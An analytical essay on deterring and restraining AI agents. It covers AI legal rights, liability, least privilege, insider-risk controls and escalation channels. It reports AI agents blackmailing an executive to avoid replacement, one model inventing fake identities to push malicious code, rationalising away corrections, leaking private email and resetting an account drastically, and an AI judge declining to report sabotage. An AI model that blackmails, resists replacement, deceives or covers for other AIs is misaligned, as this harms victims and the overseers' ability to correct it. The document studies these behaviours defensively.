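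The argument from survival is particularly weak for blackmail. Competition removes companies that lose money, but a company loses money over blackmail only when somebody reports it, and victims often won't. An A-corp that blackmailed people successfully and discreetly could therefore grow at the expense of honest ones.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue for the much larger change of letting AI systems make contracts, own property and bring tort claims in their own right. They are concerned with violent conflict between humanity and AI systems of roughly human ability, a far larger danger than blackmail in an office. But their reasoning also starts from an AI that already expects deletion, which is what made Johnson's agent so hard to deter.

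They model the conflict as a two-player game in which humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes shutting an AI down or retraining it, and an AI attack is anything that might stop humans from pursuing their own goals. Each side aims to disable the other permanently, because a partial attack invites retaliation. In each cell below, the AIs' payoff comes first. The payoffs are illustrative, and the result depends on their relative sizes.

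| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome where neither side can gain by changing its own choice.

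Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal penalty would not deter AIs from attacking, because the AIs already expect the worst that humans can do to them. They cite the economist George Stigler's point that a death penalty leaves no room for a heavier punishment. The law would have to give the AIs something they could lose.

A right not to be switched off seems the obvious candidate. Suppose humans may make the AIs work for them but may not delete them, and that when an AI obeys, it gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. Peace then becomes the equilibrium, because the AIs prefer obeying to a mutual attack, which would give them 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting the AIs to leaving them alone, which would give humans 3,000.

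But the arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be only 3,999 to divide in that cell. The AIs would obey only if they received more than 1,000, and humans would prefer the arrangement only if they received more than 3,000, so no division could satisfy both. Every gain for the AIs is a loss for humans, so the AIs would have reason to expect humans to withdraw the right later.

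### How trade is meant to change the result

Contracts could avoid this problem because both sides gain from them. In the paper's example, a seller values her goods at 1 and a buyer values them at 6. If he pays 3, each ends up with 3, compared with 1 each if they don't trade. Without a court, either could cheat by keeping both the goods and the money, so neither would trade. With enforceable contracts, a cheater can be sued, so each does best by keeping the bargain. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing power it could use as it liked.

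A payoff of 3 is tiny beside the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack ends the game, while trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001 in total. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the whole game then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

If humans trade, the AIs now do better by trading than by attacking. But mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because an AI that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Trade makes peace stable once both sides expect it, but doesn't give either side a reason to expect it.

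The result also depends on the AI's patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than earlier ones) and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. If each trade is worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than 5,000. The possibility of replacement has a similar effect, since an AI that may not be there for the next trade has less reason to count on it.

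A known end date is a worse problem. The paper acknowledges that cooperation emerges only if the number of rounds is not fixed in advance. In a last round, an attack brings 5,000 and a trade brings 3. Both sides can foresee this, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An agent that knows it will be wiped at five o'clock is in its last round, so it has the same incentive to attack.

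The argument for peace also requires that humans keep having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could make this possible even after AIs become better at every task. In their example, Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Alice hires her anyway, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers. But if it were short of energy, which humans also need to live, it would do better to take the energy for itself, and the argument would fail.

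The paper cites evidence that trade reduces violence among people. In one randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But people and countries usually expect to be around next year, and that condition is in doubt for an AI agent.

### What rights would do to a blackmailer

An agent with private-law rights could lose its property, contracts and expected future trade. The prospect of that loss might not stop it from blackmailing Johnson if he could still delete it. Salib and Goldstein include tort claims in their package because an AI that humans could freely destroy would face threats instead of genuine offers, though they admit that their account of these claims is somewhat vague. If the claims protected the agent from deletion, or made the company pay for deleting it, the agent would have a future worth protecting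 and much less reason to threaten anyone.

That protection would put everyone else at greater risk. Switching an agent off is the simplest way to stop it from hurting someone, and it is what Shambaugh asked Rathbun's operator to do. An operator who first had to consider the agent's legal claims might hesitate.

Property and contract rights would also give an agent new leverage. Like Berman's shopkeeper, an agent that owned its work could refuse to hand over a report until it got what it wanted. That would be lawful bargaining, but the manager waiting for the report might feel much the same pressure as from a threat.

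Salib and Goldstein don't claim that current AI systems need these rights. They call these systems "low-power", meaning that humans can reliably control them, but that judgement has looked less secure since the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026. Their model also assumes that a player either tries to disable the other side permanently or leaves it alone, whereas an agent that blackmails an executive may want to change only one decision.

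### Does personhood launder responsibility?

Critics fear that companies would use artificial persons to escape blame. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use robots with legal personality as liability shields. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has called for a ban on businesses run by algorithms because he thinks such businesses would be useful mostly for crime.

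Suppose a firm puts its office agent in a separate company with $10,000 in the bank, and the agent does $500,000 of harm to an executive. If the firm is liable only for what it invested, $490,000 of that harm goes uncompensated. The firm also has less reason to take precautions than if it had run the agent itself.

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the owners of A-corps, so the objection applies to their plan. They reply that owners would still face some liability. Courts can already make owners pay personally when a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud, and people who order a wrong or negligently build a harmful system would remain liable for their own conduct. Owners would also have to register, which many American states don't require for ordinary limited liability companies. If these safeguards proved insufficient, Arbel and colleagues would accept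 unlimited liability.

The reply is persuasive when an owner sets up an A-corp to commit fraud. It is weaker when the owner just keeps little money in the company, because courts are reluctant to set limited liability aside and a victim can't count on them to do so. Unlimited liability would answer the objection completely, since the agent's assets would then add to what the victim could already claim, not replace any of it. But Arbel and colleagues rely on limited liability as the incentive for people to use A-corps voluntarily, so without it the law would probably have to require A-corps from the start.

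Leibo and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from treating personhood as all or nothing. They describe it as a bundle of rights and responsibilities from which a society can assign an entity only those that solve a practical problem. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. Similarly, an AI agent could be subject to sanctions without having a vote. This weakens the objection that any legal status for AI leads to human rights for software, but a status that carried only responsibilities could still shield an owner from liability if the agent's responsibilities replaced the owner's.

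Some legislatures have already rejected legal personhood for AI. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny it to AI, along with animals and features of the environment. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused, but by 2020 it said that AI systems have no legal personality.

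Such laws would rule out the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. Developers could still train agents to obey the law, and owners could still set money aside for an agent's victims. The effect on A-corps is less certain, because the legal person would be a company with human owners. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that software can govern, although legislators wrote those statutes for blockchain projects.

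## The view that agents must be restrained because they cannot be punished

Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to hold both AI agents and their owners accountable, which requires agents to have something to lose. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, would instead leave agents with nothing to lose and limit what they can do.

### Accountability asymmetry

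DeBardeleben begins with why people trust a human delegate. A patient usually knows little about her doctor's character, so she relies partly on the hospital and the profession, which trained him, review his work and can end his career. The doctor knows this before he decides on a treatment.

An AI agent has no career to lose. After it does harm, engineers can retrain the model, take away its tools or shut it down, which might keep it from doing the same thing again. But these measures change the software after the harm, whereas the prospect of a penalty influences a person's choice before they act. The people who do face consequences, such as the operator's managers, didn't choose the act. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

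An agent can foresee the consequences of its actions without bearing them. The office agent in the California example might correctly predict that its threat will ruin the executive, bring a lawsuit against the company and cause engineers to delete the agent. If its goal is to keep the project alive, it may send the threat anyway. Better prediction could even help it choose a more effective threat.

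A sanction against an agent could also fail to reach it. Leibo and colleagues point out that an agent may be able to copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted company sometimes close it and open another. A human blackmailer who changes his name has the same body, so the police can still arrest him.

DeBardeleben accepts that developers could in principle build agents that care about their future. But he says that most deployed systems have no durable preferences about themselves, and that any apparent continuity usually lies in the software around the model, such as its memory files. He also warns that an agent with a strong interest in its own survival would have a reason to resist shutdown, or to hide its defects so that people kept trusting it.

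Anthropic's blackmail experiments bear on both replies. They cast some doubt on the first, because the models acted as if they had a stake in surviving past five o'clock. But that stake arose within a single session, and the experiments don't show that it would last long enough for a court case months later to matter. The warning about survival fares much better. Models threatened Johnson when he was about to replace them, so the same interest that might make a penalty effective also gave them a motive for blackmail. An agent indifferent to its own survival would be harder to deter but would have one less reason to threaten anyone. (It could still have others, since a goal conflict alone was enough to make models leak documents.)

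Supporters of ordinary liability object, with good reason, that nobody tries to punish an autopilot, and the law manages by holding manufacturers and airlines responsible. DeBardeleben largely agrees and would keep the deploying organisation liable, but he argues that knowing who will pay after a failure doesn't settle how to prevent it. A company that fears a lawsuit still has to do something to the agent before the agent acts, and restraints are the obvious option. His position is therefore compatible with liability for companies. It conflicts much more sharply with proposals to give agents interests of their own.

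He also thinks good training is no substitute for restraint. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported low levels of misaligned behaviour but still restricted access to the model, because its hacking ability could do serious damage. The following month, in AISI's test, Mythos 5 invented colleagues to put pressure on a maintainer. Because AISI was a trusted user, the access restrictions did not protect the maintainer, who needed a limit on what the model could reach.

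In Becker's formula, deterrence depends on the expected penalty, which may be zero for software. Restraint instead reduces the gain from an offence or removes the opportunity to commit it, so it can work even on an agent that has no goal except its task. In the earlier invented example, 100 cornered agents made 96 blackmail attempts a year. If nine in ten of them had been unable to read the mail containing the secret, there would have been about ten attempts, without any change to the model.

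### Limits on an office email agent

The main idea behind these restraints, which engineers call least privilege, is much older than AI agents. *SkillScope* (2026) quotes the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who wrote that a program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An accounting program, for example, doesn't need access to personnel files.

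Operators usually enforce such limits outside the model, in the software that controls access to mail and files. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) notes that these limits hold whatever the model does. Prompt instructions are weaker, as Anthropic found when its prohibitions only partly worked.

OpenAI recommended several other restraints in its 2023 white paper. A person should approve actions that are costly and hard to undo, and some actions should be off limits. Users should always be able to stop an agent or withdraw its access, and the agent should not be able to prevent this. Actions that people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those they approve in advance.

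Each of these limits removes a different kind of leverage, and the California company could apply all of them to its office agent, whose job was to keep one software project on schedule.

| Limit on the agent | Leverage it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the project's mail and calendar | Most secrets, including the affair | Private matters that people mention in project mail |
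| Writes only to the project team unless a person approves | Exposure to the executive's wife, the board or the public | Pressure on the team; approvers who don't look closely |
| Never has sole control of a password, payment or file | Withholding something people need | Some delay while a person takes over |
| Needs approval to copy in more people or keep repeating a request | Embarrassment in front of colleagues | One awkward message |
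| Loses access as soon as an authorised person withdraws it | Threats that require further action | Messages it has already sent |

The limit on reading is the most effective one against blackmail, because an agent can't use a secret it never saw. In Johnson's case, the model learned from the company's email about the affair, which gave it the means for blackmail, and about its own replacement, which gave it the motive. Blocking its access to those messages would have removed both.

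Limits on an agent's ability to send messages work by making its threats hard to believe. If the executive knows that the agent can't write to his wife without approval, he can dismiss the threat and forward it to the IT department. The bluff may still work if he doesn't know this, so a company should tell its staff what its agents can and can't do.

OpenAI warned that people who have to approve many actions will do it quickly and without much thought. An operator can reduce the burden by requiring approval only for messages that could do lasting damage. Suppose an agent sends 200 messages a day and each takes two minutes to check. Checking them all would take six hours and 40 minutes. If the operator requires approval only for the ten that go to people outside the project team, checking takes 20 minutes. The method still depends on reviewers who notice a veiled threat and feel able to stop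 it.

Withdrawing an agent's access is the least useful limit by itself. It can't undo an email the agent has already sent, and the prospect of losing access set off the blackmail in Anthropic's experiment. It works best as a backup to other limits, for an agent that already has little to threaten anyone with.

Operators also have a reason to choose limits that protect themselves rather than other people. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that the person who gives an agent permission and the person who later needs a remedy are often different people. Running Rathbun on an isolated machine, for example, protected its operator but not Shambaugh. Requiring review before publication would have protected Shambaugh, but the operator would have had to do the reviewing. An operator who never pays for harm to strangers has little reason to accept that work, so the argument for restraint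 also depends on liability.

### What the agents in *Agents of Chaos* gave away

*Agents of Chaos* provides the most detailed evidence against relying on an agent's discretion, as an operator would by giving it the whole mailbox and trusting it to keep private things private. In February 2026, the researchers set up six agents on OpenClaw, the software that Rathbun's operator also used. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run any command on their own machines and rewrite their own instructions. Most of the researchers who tested the agents did not own the ones they approached.

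The agents did most of what these strangers asked, as long as the request didn't look harmful. One researcher told an agent called Ash that he was short of time and needed a list of recent emails. Ash sent him a file listing 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, Ash sent the text of nine emails unrelated to him.

Another agent, Jarvis, managed the mailbox of a fictional owner. The researchers had planted an email containing the owner's Social Security number, bank account number and medical details. Jarvis refused when a stranger asked for the Social Security number, but when the stranger asked for the full email, Jarvis sent it unredacted. The agent seemed to recognise a sensitive request but not sensitive content. A limit on which emails it could open would have protected the information in both cases.

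Asking a person for approval didn't always help either. A researcher who didn't own Ash had told it a secret by email and wanted the email deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email account. It checked with her again before going ahead, and she approved each time. The reset disabled Ash's email, which its owner had to reinstall, and left the secret in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash had asked for permission before taking a drastic step, but it had asked the researcher when it should have asked its owner.

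In this study, people mostly pressured agents rather than the other way around. One researcher complained that Ash had named him in a public post and rejected each remedy it offered as inadequate. Ash deleted names from its memory files, showed him what it had removed and finally agreed to leave the chat server. When Ash's owner told it that the server was Ash's and that it could stay, it immediately dropped its promise to leave. In a test held after the main two weeks, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and had it send made-up accusations against a named man to its entire mailing list. Rathbun's article harmed a reputation because that agent apparently chose to attack someone, whereas Ash did similar work on an impostor's instructions.

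The researchers attribute many of these failures to the lack of what they call a stakeholder model, a reliable representation of whom the agent serves and what it owes to everyone else. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or coercive. Lacking such a model is also a problem for proposals that agents should follow the law, because whether it is legal to hand over an email often depends on who is asking.

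The agents also refused many requests. They would not forge an email's sender or alter stored messages, and one rejected more than 14 versions of an attempt to make it spread harmful instructions. The study was designed to find weaknesses and does not report failure rates. Its setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly, so a more careful operator should expect fewer problems.

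None of the cases involved an agent blackmailing anyone, but they matter here because an agent with no wish to coerce can still reveal a secret to someone who wants to use it for coercion. Limiting what an agent can access protects against both blackmail by the agent and leaks of this kind, whereas training it not to make threats protects only against the blackmail. *AgentDAM* (2025), which tests agents that use websites, also found that agents sometimes revealed private information their task didn't require, even during ordinary tasks.

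### Agents as insiders

Organisations have long faced the risk that trusted people will misuse their access, which they call insider risk. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) urge the American government to extend its insider-risk programmes to AI models that handle sensitive work. They come from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

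They reduce insider risk to two elements, authorised access and an action that causes damage, and list blackmail among the damaging behaviours. Both elements fit an AI model. The official definitions also cover people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so an agency can act on insider risk without establishing intent, the step at which most criminal charges over an agent's conduct fail. But most of the existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so a programme that follows them literally may not cover software.

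Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by staff. That describes the damage reasonably well, since a leaked file is equally public whoever leaked it. It describes the remedies less accurately, because some control access and others act on the person.

Measures that control access carry over well from human insiders to AI agents. Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco, gained leverage by denying the city administrative control over parts of its own network. A city can guard against this by making sure that nobody has sole control, a precaution that works whether or not the engineer is human, loyal or afraid of prison. Monitoring activity on sensitive networks and promptly withdrawing access carry over for the same reason.

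Separation of duties means that the person who proposes a sensitive action can't also approve it. A clerk may prepare a payment, for example, but someone else has to release it. DeBardeleben bases much of his proposal on this rule. He calls it engineered heterogeneity when he applies it to AI systems. The reviewer needs a different task, different information or a different design from the agent it checks.

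This requirement is stricter for agents than for staff. Two clerks who conspire each risk their jobs and must fear that the other will confess. These risks don't deter two copies of one model, which may not even need to conspire because they are likely to make the same judgement. DeBardeleben cites an Anthropic experiment in which an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge declined to report it because it shared the objection. Models from different developers are better, although he cautions that similar training data can give them similar blind spots. A human reviewer with no stake in the project is safer for a message that could ruin someone.

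Vetting designed for people works poorly on AI agents. American security clearance investigators look into a person's allegiance, debts, drinking and foreign ties because these give some idea of what might tempt or corrupt them. An AI model has no debts or relatives abroad. It may write that it is loyal to the company, but it has no record of staying loyal when that required a sacrifice. A clearance also applies to one person, whereas an operator can replace the model behind an agent overnight and keep the agent's name and email address.

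Pistillo and colleagues propose testing as the replacement, with each model facing adversarial trials in conditions close to its intended work. In one respect this is better than vetting. No employer can put a recruit through the same temptation a thousand times and count how often he gives in, but a tester can do that with a model, and the result applies to every copy. The drawback is that models sometimes recognise a test. (Human vetting fails too. The FBI official Robert Hanssen passed secrets to a foreign power for decades before anyone caught him.)

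Insider-risk programmes also try to reach troubled employees before a grievance turns into sabotage. A manager can offer help, and the employee usually has reasons to accept it, such as keeping a salary and a reputation. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a channel for raising objections, which researchers have tested. Fear of dismissal has no good equivalent. An operator can dismiss an agent, but an agent without lasting interests won't change its behaviour to avoid dismissal, and one with such interests may fight it.

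### Does a useful agent need wide access?

The main practical objection is that these limits would make the product much less useful. People want an assistant that can find the right document without being told where it is and handle requests nobody anticipated. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) concedes that least privilege is harder to achieve for agents because their value lies in this flexibility. It is also often hard to know in advance what access a task will require. An agent asked to find out why a project is late might need the calendar, the budget or an executive's private correspondence with a supplier.

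As a result, many operators don't try. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has access to all of its tools, even those the current task doesn't need, and the user who could restrict it may know nothing about security. Agents given that freedom don't reliably limit themselves to the tools they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

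One reply is that a computer can adjust an agent's permissions for every task, which would be impractical for a human employee. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of this approach, using 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task was labelled with the permissions it required, out of a possible 15. A small language model predicted those permissions from the text of the task, and the agent would receive only the predicted permissions that its department also allowed.

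Noyan gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its danger, so an agent with all 15 had an exposure score of 31. Limiting agents to their department's permissions reduced exposure by 27.9%, and adding limits for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%. But 21% of the test tasks then lost at least one permission they needed, so the agent would have had to ask for it or fail. Noyan had decided beforehand that anything above 10% would be too high for a real company.

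The 84.4% slightly overstates the system's performance, because it includes permissions that were removed by mistake. Permissions granted without need matter more for blackmail. Reading email was among the three permissions most often granted unnecessarily, which together made up 58% of all unnecessary grants, so the permission that gives an agent access to people's secrets was one of the hardest to withhold accurately. Permission to email outsiders was easier to improve. When Noyan replaced the model's prediction for that permission with a fixed list of approved uses, the share of tasks losing a permission fell from 21% to 18%.

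These figures support a compromise more than either side. A refusal rate of one task in five would annoy most users, but the refusals needn't be final. An agent can ask for access to one more folder, just as an employee without a key asks a colleague to open a cupboard. The interruption takes a minute, while a standing right to read everyone's mail exposes the whole company all year. The requests become a serious problem if they are so frequent that people grant them all without looking.

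Training could reduce the friction. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to finish tasks without using more authority than necessary. The share of new tasks it completed safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, which is evidence against the idea that a restrained agent must be less capable. The tasks involved computer commands and similar tools, and none involved office politics. Tu and Tu also say that such training can't replace outside limits. A model that usually chooses the less powerful tool could still choose a more powerful one under pressure.

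Another weakness of the objection is that the danger often comes from a combination of kinds of access, not from the amount alone. An agent that reads all of a company's mail but can only write summaries for one manager has few ways to use the secrets it finds. An agent that writes to customers all day but never sees internal mail has little to threaten anyone with. Many jobs need access to secrets or a wide audience, but not both. DeBardeleben would therefore match the controls to what an agent can change and how hard the change is to undo, and would leave a harmless drafting assistant mostly alone.

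Some jobs, such as an executive's personal assistant, require an agent to both read private mail and answer it, so dividing permissions can't keep the agent from learning things that could hurt its employer. Human assistants have the same power, and employers accept the risk partly because an assistant who abused it would lose a great deal. With an agent, the employer has to rely on the model's training and on someone checking what it sends. *Agents of Chaos* acknowledges that restricting autonomy makes such systems less valuable, but considers the restriction critical where an agent has no other safeguards.

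## Whether rules, reporting channels and penalties change what agents do

Access limits alone won't make an agent safe if its job is to read and answer an executive's private mail, so the employer also has to influence what the agent chooses to do. With human staff, employers use rules, someone to complain to and the threat of punishment. Researchers have tried versions of all three on AI agents, but there is far less evidence on punishment than on the other two.

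### An independent place to object

Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, reused Anthropic's fictional office scenario but changed the workplace instead of the model. The safeguards came from two bodies of research on people. Research on the "critical pathway" traces how a troubled employee under stress moves towards sabotage, and where the organisation could have stepped in. Situational crime prevention aims to make an offence harder, riskier, less rewarding or more difficult to excuse, without trying to change the offender's character.

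Gomez tested ten models in 66,600 runs. Without any safeguard, the models resorted to blackmail in 38.73% of runs. That figure is an average across all models and versions of the scenario, so it isn't comparable with the 96% Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4 alone.

The most effective safeguard was an escalation channel run by someone outside the dispute. An agent that used it was guaranteed a pause and an independent review. With the channel, blackmail fell from 38.73% of runs to 1.21%, and when Gomez added an email bulletin about compliance, it fell to 0.85%.

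Anthropic's prohibitions cut blackmail by about 60%, while Gomez's reporting channel cut it by 97%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, but the gap is large.

### Deterrence, obedience or a better option?

The channel carried no penalty, so the fall from 3,873 to 121 is hard to describe as deterrence. The chance of conviction and the size of the punishment stayed the same. The channel instead changed what the agent could gain by acting lawfully, which Becker's model also takes into account. Johnson's agent had to choose between blackmail and deletion, and a guaranteed pause would have given it another way to pursue its goal.

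That explanation doesn't cover all of Gomez's results. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, sometimes used the affair to pressure people even when the models faced no goal conflict and no imminent loss of autonomy. The channel eliminated this coercion too, and it can't have done so by offering a reprieve, because nothing threatened the agent in those runs. A better explanation for those runs is that the models had learned where to take a sensitive matter and obeyed. An instruction on what to do with a secret may also be easier for an agent to follow than one that only prohibits certain uses of it.

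Why agents use the channel matters to an employer. Agents that use it because it might save them will stop once they learn that the reviewers always refuse, while agents that use it because someone told them to will continue. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling the agents that every past appeal had failed.

The compliance bulletin, the safeguard most like a warning, was added on top of the reporting channel. It prevented a further 36 cases in 10,000, nearly a third of those that remained, but this gives little idea of what a bulletin would do alone.

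Reporting can also do harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the channel 19 percentage points more often when the chief technology officer was having the affair than when the chief executive was, and Grok 4 used it 7 points more often. Gomez could not tell from the models' output whether this was harmless or reflected early recognition of a possible threat. Either way, an executive whose affair is reported to an independent reviewer loses control of his secret even if nobody blackmails him, so an employer would need to limit what an agent may include in a report.

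Promising a review cost nothing in the simulation, but a real company would have to pay reviewers and pause its plans whenever an agent objected.

### Replaying the British incident

Gomez's agents knew about the channel before they threatened anyone. AISI's July incident gave researchers a chance to test what happens when a warning comes later. In October 2026, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the run in which Mythos 5 invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting harmful code.

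Both teams replayed the run by restarting the model from a chosen point in the record, sometimes after editing what it had read or written, and simulating the internet's responses. This allowed a comparison that real incidents usually lack, between what the agent did and what it would have done if one thing had been different.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) presents the company's analysis, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) summarises the replay results:

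| Where the replay started | Edit to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | None | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Before the attack | Model's own reasoning notes that real people might be harmed | Began the attack in 13% |
| Middle or late in the attack | None | Stopped in 2% |
| Middle or late in the attack | Record shows that the developers are real | Stopped in 5% |

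A thought about harm prevented most attacks when it came early and almost none when it came late. Anthropic suggests that the model had built up "momentum". The way the late starting points were chosen could also explain the result. Each came from a run in which the model had already convinced itself to attack, and it could still read its arguments in the record. The 2% rate from these late points may therefore be lower than the rate at which agents in general abandon an attack.

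The early result is also less useful than it looks, because the researchers wrote the concern into the model's own reasoning, which an operator normally can't do. An operator can put a reminder in the instructions, but the model may not use it in its reasoning.

Bot Mutiny lists other limits that Anthropic acknowledged. A Claude model generated the simulated internet's responses, the replays may not have matched the original conditions, and the counts came from AI classifiers that the researchers could not fully check by hand.

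### Sixteen corrections and one order

AISI's researchers tested whether better information would stop the attack (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers edited such a summary at the point where the model was about to submit its harmful code, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was live.

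Mythos 5 continued in all 25 replays that included the full set of 16, where continuing meant preparing, attempting or completing a harmful action. With 25 replays, the true rate of stopping could still be as high as about one in ten.

The researchers also questioned the model without letting it resume the task. With about four corrections in the summary, it answered more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its rate of attack did not change.

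Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked when they would have said, if asked, that a real person would suffer. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but not in the others.

Finally, the researchers kept the 16 factual corrections and added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 then continued the attack in three of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues find those three worrying. A human tester who ignored such an order once would probably lose his job. But the order also stopped 22 attacks that the corrections alone had not. That suggests the model responds more to being told what to do than to learning whom it will hurt. This would be a problem for deterrence, because a threat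 of punishment is a statement about consequences.

Rules worked less well in the original test, where the task description had mistakenly put the intended route to the solution off limits. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs that contained the error. The order in the summary may have worked better because it was blunter or because the model had read it more recently, but neither test can show which.

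Another incident shows more clearly that permission affects what agents do. In September 2026, Anthropic analysed a case in which Claude Opus 4.7, during a hacking exercise, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The model had recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. When the researchers replayed the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5, which had uploaded harmful software to a public library in a separate incident, stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

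### Finding reasons to continue

Mythos 5 could ignore so many corrections partly because it was good at explaining them away. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of bad argument models gave that the maintainer was simulated. When they asked Mythos 5 whether he was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in his project in 90% of its answers, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial world, though the date was correct.

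Some of the model's arguments were circular. It reasoned that no responsible exercise would require attacking a stranger, so this stranger had to be part of the exercise.

All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Mythos 5 also produced more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion allowed them to finish a task. They had no access to the training details, so this is a guess. Anthropic did have access, but it found no definitive root cause when it investigated similar reasoning in the earlier incidents.

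In situational crime prevention, an employer can remove excuses for breaking a rule, for example by posting a sign so that nobody can claim ignorance of it. But Mythos 5 could produce a new excuse after each correction.

Excuses also weaken any threat of punishment. Becker's formula multiplies the penalty by the offender's own estimate of the probability of being punished. An agent that has decided its victim is fictional expects no complaint and no penalty, so a heavier penalty would not deter it.

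Many agents may act without estimating the penalty. In the AISI replays where a model attacked, its written reasoning mentioned harm to real people 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. An agent that doesn't think about its victim may not think about the penalty either.

### Newer models, and AISI's doubt

Newer models did much better in Anthropic's replays. The rates for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and one of the company's internal research models ranged from 0% to 13%, according to Bot Mutiny. Kumari reports the same range in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

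AISI also wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent had failed at a hacking exercise and could attack an outsider's software to get further. Its researchers recorded how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to the outsider, and read the models' reasoning to see why an attack did not go ahead.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
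| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it couldn't see how to carry out the attack, so it might score higher against an easier target, as might a more capable successor. This supports DeBardeleben's case for restraints, since obstacles stopped a model that might not have held back without them. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because most of its runs hit a length limit before they were due to end. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is difficult to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly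 stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

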